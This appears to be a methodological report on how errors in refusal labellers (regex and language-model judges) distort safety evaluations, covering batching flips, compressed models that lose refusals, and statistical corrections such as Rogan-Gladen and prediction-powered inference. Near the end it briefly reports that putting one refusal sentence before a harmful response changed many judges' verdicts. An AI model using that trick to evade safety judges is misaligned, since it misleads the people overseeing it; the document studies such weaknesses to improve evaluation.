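The unsafe direction is still uncertain. All three conditions share the same baseline, the responses to prompts processed alone. If the regex mislabelled a baseline response, or the model happened to refuse a borderline request in the baseline, that prompt could flip in all three conditions. The 31 flips may therefore come from little more than a dozen prompts. The published confidence interval of 75% to 97% unsafe treats the flips as independent, so it is too narrow. The labels here also came from a regex,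 not from the blinded judge that an appendix describes.

### What the kernel test shows

In the last batching experiment, Kadadekar looked for the cause by rerunning 55 cases in which a label had flipped. Each case ran twice on the server software, vLLM, once with its standard kernels (small programs that carry out calculations on the graphics chip) and once with an optional set whose results don't depend on batch size.

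| Kernels | Cases | Changes in text | Changes in label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Independent of batch size | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The 55 cases appear to be the 44 corrected safety flips plus 11 control flips. The result is strong evidence that the standard kernels cause these text changes on the hardware tested.

A regex gives identical texts identical labels, so when the text stops changing, the labels stop changing too, whether or not they are right. *Conclusive Report 138-143* argues that the loss of text changes reduces the worry about scoring errors, but the new kernels would remove a reworded refusal as well as a real change in behaviour. If the share of genuine flips were 27%, as in the human review, only about 6 of the 22 label flips would be genuine.

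The cases were also unstable. The first study ran on a laptop's graphics chip. On the data-centre chip used for this test, 33 of the 55 cases showed no label flip even with the standard kernels, and only 15 of the other 22 flipped in their original direction. The rate of 22 in 55 isn't an estimate of how often flips occur in ordinary use, because every case had flipped before.

### Falls of 11 to 68 points

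In the study of compressed models, Kadadekar examined 51 variants of six models to find out whether a developer can skip safety tests when compression leaves the quality of ordinary answers intact. Kadadekar calls a variant a "hidden danger" if quality stays within 2 points of the baseline while refusal falls by at least 10 points. Nine variants met this definition, and a tenth met a looser one that allows a 5-point change in quality. The drops in refusal ranged from 11.4 to 68.2 points. The largest was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose.

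These falls appear to come from regex counts, because the paper calls them "direct" refusal and separately reports the refusal rates measured by its main judge, Gemma 3. The table compares the two measures.

| Compression method | Largest fall among the ten variants, direct count | Largest change for any model, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 13.6 | 8.2 |
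| Q2_K (2-bit) | 12.3 | 16.4 |

For the worst 4-bit variants, refusal collapsed whichever labeller is used, though the size of the fall differs. For the 3-bit variant, the choice of labeller affects whether it counts as a hidden danger. Its direct count fell by 13.6 points, but by Gemma's labels no model's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points at 3-bit, so the variant would miss the 10-point threshold.

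Compression also changed how the models refused, which makes differential error likely. Variants with larger falls in refusal tended to write longer refusals and open them in more varied ways. In the worst Llama variant, the share of refusals with the most common opening dropped by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Both changes can make a regex less sensitive. This loss of sensitivity is unlikely to produce a false fall of 60 points, especially since Gemma's labels also showed a fall of more than 50, but it could account for much of a fall of 12.

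#### The 20-point rule

Kadadekar flags a variant for "measurement divergence" when the refusal rates from the judge and the regex differ by at least 20 points. The widest gap was 65.5 points, for a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B. The rule is a sensible way to catch a labeller that has failed completely, but it tests the wrong quantity for a study of changes in refusal, as two hypothetical variants show.

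| | Regex, before and after | Judge, before and after | Gap after compression | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | 90% → 75% | 92% → 91% | 16 points | No |
| Variant 2 | 50% → 35% | 90% → 75% | 40 points | Yes |

In the first variant, the labellers disagree about whether refusal changed, and the rule doesn't flag it. In the second, they agree on a 15-point fall, but the rule flags a problem. The Mistral case may resemble the second, since Gemma's labels showed a change of no more than 2.7 points for any model at that compression level. The rule also compares only totals, so opposite disagreements on individual responses cancel out. Five of the ten falls are smaller than 20 points, so a gap between labellers large enough to explain any of them could go unflagged. Comparing the change found by each labeller would be a better check.

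#### The second judge

Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses, and none of the ten variants changed category, even though, by the published agreement rates, it gave a different label to about 12% of responses on the refusal tasks. It was stricter about harmful answers with disclaimers, which lowered refusal rates but apparently didn't change the pattern.

This is convincing for the largest falls but less so for the smallest. The ten percentages all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 220. The smallest fall is 25 prompts and the threshold is 22, so four changed labels would move that variant below the threshold. It is also unclear why the 3-bit variant kept its category when Gemma's figures put it below the threshold. If the categories rest on the regex count, a new judge could not have changed them. Kadadekar proposes a human check of the cases where the two judges disagree.

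### Does temperature 0 make a judge repeatable?

The regex in the batching studies at least gives identical texts the same label. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether a language-model judge does the same, using an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set the judge's temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline responses passed only about half the time.

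Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts change less often but didn't make them fully consistent. In 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when the settings allowed the judge to consider only the most likely token. This shows that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a fixed verdict, but it can't give an error rate for ordinary responses, because there were only seven items and they were chosen for being difficult. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer offer a temperature setting.

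Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also saw judges change their votes at temperature 0. They attribute this partly to randomness in the software that runs the model, and note that this randomness can change a vote only when the judge rates the two options almost equally. Judges are therefore subject to the same rounding effects that the batching studies tried to measure in other models.

Variation in a judge's repeated scores affects averages much less than individual labels. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses for flattery five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread between repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature (correlation with the intended order about 0.88). An inconsistent judge can therefore be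 adequate for studying a large change in refusal, but not for finding rare flips, which depends on individual labels.

In the batching experiment, a judge that gave two different labels to 1% of identical texts would have added about 70 false flips to about 10 real ones. Labelling each distinct text only once removes most of the false flips. But about 560 pairs differ in wording, and these would still add about six at the same error rate.

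Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote makes labels more consistent for some responses. If a judge labels a response "refused" nine times in ten, two single labels disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of five labels each disagree only 1.7% of the time. If the judge is evenly split, the disagreement stays at 50% even with voting.

The same caution applies to published flip rates. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the seed should make no difference, yet the 5.1% rate is ten times the uncorrected rate in the batching study. The model's text could have varied between runs, or the judge could have labeled the same text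 differently.

Tamba recommends publishing how often the judge disagrees with itself next to the safety scores. That would show how many flips to expect from the judge alone, but not how many labels are wrong. The regex in the batching study was perfectly repeatable, but 46 of the 63 flips the reviewer read were false.

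## Ways to correct for an imperfect judge

A researcher with an imperfect judge can estimate its error rates and adjust the results for them, use human labels to correct its average, combine several judges' labels by vote, or have people check the labels that decide the result. Only voting needs no human labels, but it is the least dependable method.

### Inverting the error formula

The observed refusal rate q depends on the true rate p and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A researcher who knows both error rates can therefore solve for p:

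p = (q + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models. The error rates come from a sample of responses that people have labelled.

Suppose a judge labels 1,480 of 2,000 responses "refused" (74%). People label another 200 responses and find 160 refusals. The judge correctly labels 144 of the 160 refusals and 36 of the 40 non-refusals, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and its J is 0.80. The corrected refusal rate is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.80.

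The confidence interval has to allow for chance variation in the observed rate and in both error rates. With n judge labels, m1 human-labelled refusals and m0 human-labelled non-refusals, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m0 + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m1] / J²

This gives a 95% interval of 74.3% to 85.7%, or 73.9% to 85.9% with the small-sample adjustments that the paper recommends. The interval around the raw rate, 72.1% to 75.9%, is much narrower and does not contain the true value.

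However, the 200 human labels alone also give 80%, with an interval of 74.5% to 85.5%, so the 2,000 judge labels have added nothing. The paper works out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. The table shows this result for judges whose sensitivity equals their specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | True refusal rates at which the correction is more precise |
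|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 2% to 98% |

Refusal rates for openly malicious or plainly harmless requests often fall outside these ranges. The paper also tested seven language models as judges of which chatbot answer users preferred, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

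Some jailbreak studies use a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Gao recommends reporting such a corrected rate too. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed, so the result is the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. If a judge misses a quarter of successful attacks, the corrected rate is a quarter too low.

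#### One correction for every condition

The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same refusal rate as the experiment, so a researcher could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. That works only if the error rates are the same everywhere. In the earlier example of an unblinded judge, two versions of a model each refused 80% of requests, but the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 for one version, and 0.90 and 0.95 for the other. Pooling the labelled samples gives 0.925 for both sensitivity and specificity.

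| | Original model | Safety training removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Judge's labels | 78.0% | 73.0% | 5.0 points |
| One correction for both | 82.9% | 77.1% | 5.9 points |
| A separate correction for each | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |

A shared correction subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same J. It can't remove a false difference between the rates, and dividing by J makes that difference larger.

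Fiedler shows how large the errors can be with a poor judge. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections gave a difference of −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because Mistral Large's J was only about 0.09 on Gemma's answers. In mathematics, the judge's J was not clearly different for the two models, yet the shared correction still turned a true difference of 0.3 points into −8.9.

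Safety judges in use make enough errors that this problem could be large. The group of judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives a J of 0.46. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference so that shared errors partly cancel, but its developers warn that errors may vary between attacks and systems. Dividing the measured difference by 0.46 would more than double any error that didn't cancel.

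*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate and offers a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs. People still have to label responses from each group. For two conditions like those in the 80% example above, with a J of 0.80, getting an interval of ±2 points around the difference requires about 2,700 human labels per condition, even with unlimited judge labels.

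### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels a large set of responses, and both the judge and people label a small random sample. In the sample, the judge's average label minus the human average estimates the judge's bias. The researcher subtracts this bias from the judge's average on the large set.

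For two conditions, the researcher does this in each and takes the difference. Let R be the judge's refusal rate on the large set, r its rate on the small sample, and h the human rate on the same sample. The estimate is

(RA − RB) − [(rA − hA) − (rB − hB)]

With the unblinded judge, RA − RB is 5 points. The judge's rate is 2 points below the human rate in condition A and 7 points below it in condition B. Subtracting the 5-point difference between these two gaps gives an estimated difference of zero.

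The variance is the sum of v/m + R(1 − R)/n over the two conditions, where m and n are the numbers of human and judge labels, and v is the variance of the judge's error (its label minus the human label, counting "refused" as 1 and anything else as 0). If the same prompts ran under both conditions, people should label both responses to each sampled prompt. The researcher then applies the single-condition formula to the change in label for each prompt, which keeps the benefit of pairing.

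A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Its estimate for each condition is h + λ(R − r), with λ chosen to minimise the variance. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The table compares the methods on the unblinded judge, with 200 human labels and another 1,000 judge labels in each condition, assuming that the samples match the true rates exactly.

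| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 5.0 | 1.2 to 8.8 |
| One Rogan-Gladen correction for both | 5.9 | 1.4 to 10.3 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | −7.8 to 7.8 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections | 0 | −7.5 to 7.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | −6.5 to 6.5 |
| PPI++ (λ about 0.6) | 0 | −5.4 to 5.4 |

The two wrong methods have the narrowest intervals. The order of the other methods by interval width agrees with the theory of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also show that, under their assumptions, no method is more precise for yes-or-no labels than PPI++ with the best λ.

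The main assumption behind prediction-powered estimates is that the human-labelled responses are a random sample from the condition being estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that these estimates become biased if the labelled sample has a different refusal rate from the experiment, as it would if researchers picked equal numbers of refusals and answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in that case as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. For comparing conditions, random sampling is usually the safer requirement, because researchers control the sampling but not the judge's errors.

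Even PPI++ can fail when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it got the direction right but estimated 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value of 4.8. When the judge is uninformative, the estimate depends on the labelled sample, so an unlucky sample could explain the error. In such a case, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favourable estimator.

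Research on these methods has grown quickly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists more than half a dozen applications to AI evaluation and extends the approach to studies in which earlier results guide the choice of the next comparison.

#### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, however many judge labels it adds. When the judge and the humans report the same refusal rate, ρ equals κ. The table applies the formula to two judges, each with sensitivity equal to its specificity.

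| True refusal rate | Greatest value of one human label, judge right 90% of the time | Judge right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Their best-known result is that the ceiling is 2, meaning the judge can at best halve the number of human labels, whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the score of the model it evaluates. They focus on new models that outperform their judges, but the condition is also easy to meet in safety work. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the ceiling applies to any judge that matches people on 95% of responses or fewer.

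In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no label helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task. Refusal labelling may be such a case, but at a refusal rate of 95% the judge would need to be very accurate to achieve those savings.

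They also show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of each model's responses, its uncorrected labels are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). This threshold is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement and 2 at 99%.

### Several judges and a majority vote

Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time on refusals and on other responses, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

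0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

J rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 75% would require about 1,280 responses per condition instead of 1,970.

Shared errors remove this gain. In the next table, each judge is still right 90% of the time, but all three mislabel some of the same responses. Their other errors are independent.

| Responses that all three mislabel together | Accuracy of the majority | J |
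|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| 2% | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 94.2% | 0.88 |
| 8% | 91.9% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 0.80 |

A majority vote that includes weak judges can be less accurate than the best judge alone, even if the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

Both problems seem to occur in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether language models can judge how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses, such as whether the response validated the user's delusion. Each person made 448 judgments, and their agreement had a κ of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements. Three language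 models answered the same questions.

| Judge | κ with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority of the three | 0.74 |

Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges lowered the jury's score. This probably explains part of the result, but a jury of three judges with these scores should still have reached a κ of about 0.85 if their errors were independent and the labels were balanced.

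The agreement between the judges suggests that they share errors. When errors are independent and the judges say "yes" about as often as the humans do, the κ between two judges should be close to the product of their κ values with the humans. For Gemini and Qwen that product is 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51, but their actual κ was 0.70. The other two pairs also agreed more than expected (0.51 against an expected 0.42, and 0.58 against an expected 0.38). Pooling seven different questions and mistakes in the human consensus could each account for some of the excess. With only 64 responses, the gap between the jury's 0.74 and Gemini's 0.75 is too small to show whether a jury is better or worse than its best member.

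Voting also does little to correct differential error that the judges share. If all three miss soft refusals, and one condition produces more of them, the majority vote will show a false difference too. Kadadekar plans to have the regex, Gemma and Llama vote on every response, but Llama labelled about nine in ten responses on the refusal tasks as full refusals. For those responses, the majority label is "refused" whenever either the regex or Gemma detects a refusal. A vote needs accurate judges that make different errors, and only human labels can show whether it has them.

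### Human review of flips

Human review can take less time when an experiment runs the same prompts under two conditions. If most responses don't change, the result depends on the few prompts whose labels flip, and people can read all of them. Reviewers should work blind, as described earlier, and label the two responses separately, in random order. In Kadadekar's batching study, human review removed 46 of 63 apparent flips.

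Reviewing only the pairs whose label flipped between conditions finds false changes but not missed ones, such as when a soft refusal turns into an answer and a regex labels both "complied". Both responses might also be labeled "refused" when one is a refusal and the other is a full answer with a stock disclaimer. Adding a random sample of pairs that didn't flip can reveal these missed changes, and mixing them with the flips keeps reviewers from assuming that every pair contains a change.

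Suppose 10,000 prompts produce 100 label flips, and reviewers confirm 40. Of these, 28 go from refusal to compliance and 12 go the other way, a net change of 16 towards compliance. Another 2,000 pairs differ in wording but have the same label. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 and find 5 real changes, all towards compliance. Since the sample is a quarter of these pairs, the best estimate for all 2,000 is 20 changes.

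| Source | Net change towards compliance |
|---|---|
| Confirmed flips | 16 prompts |
| Missed changes, estimated from the sample | 20 prompts |
| Total | 36 prompts (0.36%) |

Without the second sample, the researcher would have reported less than half of the effect. The estimate of 20 has a margin of about 15 either way, but it shows that the judge misses some changes.

Reviewers can skip pairs with identical text, since these can't contain a change. The batching study compared 7,020 safety pairs, of which about 500 differed in wording without a flip. If reviewers read 300 of those and found no real change, they could be 95% confident that at most three remained among the 500. If they drew the 300 from all the unflipped pairs instead, the same result would only let them conclude that they had missed at most about 70 changes, nearly twice the 36 flips the software found.

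The method loses this advantage when the experiment compares two different models, because their responses to nearly every prompt differ in wording. Prediction-powered inference on a random sample of prompts works better for those experiments.

### A fixed threshold for κ

Kadadekar uses the κ between two judges to decide how much checking a set of labels needs. One judge is enough if κ is 0.70 or more. Several judges have to vote if it is from 0.40 up to 0.70, and below 0.40 the labels are "untrustable". The published κ for Gemma and Llama was 0.6917, just under 0.70, and its 95% interval of 0.6824 to 0.7008 includes that cut-off. Because of this result, Kadadekar requires several judges in later studies, which raises the estimated cost of judging per study from about $10 to between $60 and $200.

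Setting the cut-offs in advance stops a researcher from choosing a standard that the results happen to meet. But no single value of κ can serve as the cut-off, partly because κ varies with prevalence. The table shows the rule applied to two judges that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors.

| True refusal rate | κ between the judges | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | one judge is enough |
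| 80% | 0.73 | one judge is enough |
| 95% | 0.45 | several judges |
| 99% | 0.14 | labels untrustable |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by J, which doesn't depend on prevalence in this way.

The size of the effect matters even more. If two equally accurate judges have a κ of 0.50 on balanced labels, each has a J of about 0.71, and a true fall of 40 points would appear as a fall of 28. One such judge is enough to show that refusals collapsed. By contrast, the unblinded judge agreed with the true labels at a κ of 0.82 in one condition and 0.75 in the other, but its labels still showed a five-point fall that never happened.

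A more useful check compares the effect with the change in the judge's error rates. When the true refusal rate is the same in both conditions, the judge's errors can't create a difference larger than the change in its sensitivity or specificity, whichever is greater. A researcher who can show that neither changed by more than 3 points can trust the direction of a 10-point difference, whatever κ is, but not that of a 2-point difference. Showing that neither changed by more than 1 point takes thousands of human labels, so reviewing flips or using prediction-powered inference is often more practical for small effects.

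### What to report

A two-by-two table of judge and human labels for each condition is the most useful thing a paper can print. For the unblinded judge, with 200 human labels per condition, the counts would be as follows.

| Condition | Both "refused" | Only the human | Only the judge | Neither | Sensitivity | Specificity | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 152 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
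| Safety training removed | 144 | 16 | 2 | 38 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The two κ values suggest that something changed, but the counts show that the judge missed twice as many refusals in the second condition and made half as many false positives. Readers can also use the counts to apply any of the corrections above. Timm and colleagues publish part of this breakdown. Their system wrongly flagged 4.6% of failed attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro but less than 3.0% for every other model, a gap that matters when two models' attack success rates differ by only one or two percentage points.

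Fiedler adds that a paper should state whether its rates are raw or corrected, whether the conditions share a correction, and which sources of chance variation the confidence intervals include. Gao also recommends testing the judge with adversarial text. In that study, putting one refusal sentence before a harmful response changed between 39% and 88% of the generalist judges' verdicts.

Readers also need the judge's full prompt, exact model version and temperature, because rewording the definition of refusal can change the labels more than switching judges would. A paper should list which fields the judge and the human reviewers each received and which the researchers withheld, because "we blinded the judge" is too vague to check.

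Researchers should report the number of unclear labels for each condition in the main results. Kadadekar left out 915 of 13,724 responses (6.7%) when calculating the κ between Gemma and Llama because at least one of the two had answered "unclear". Researchers comparing refusal rates should give the result twice, counting every unclear label first as a refusal and then as a non-refusal. If a judge answers "unclear" for 2% of responses in one condition and 6% in the other, that choice changes the difference between the conditions by four percentage points.
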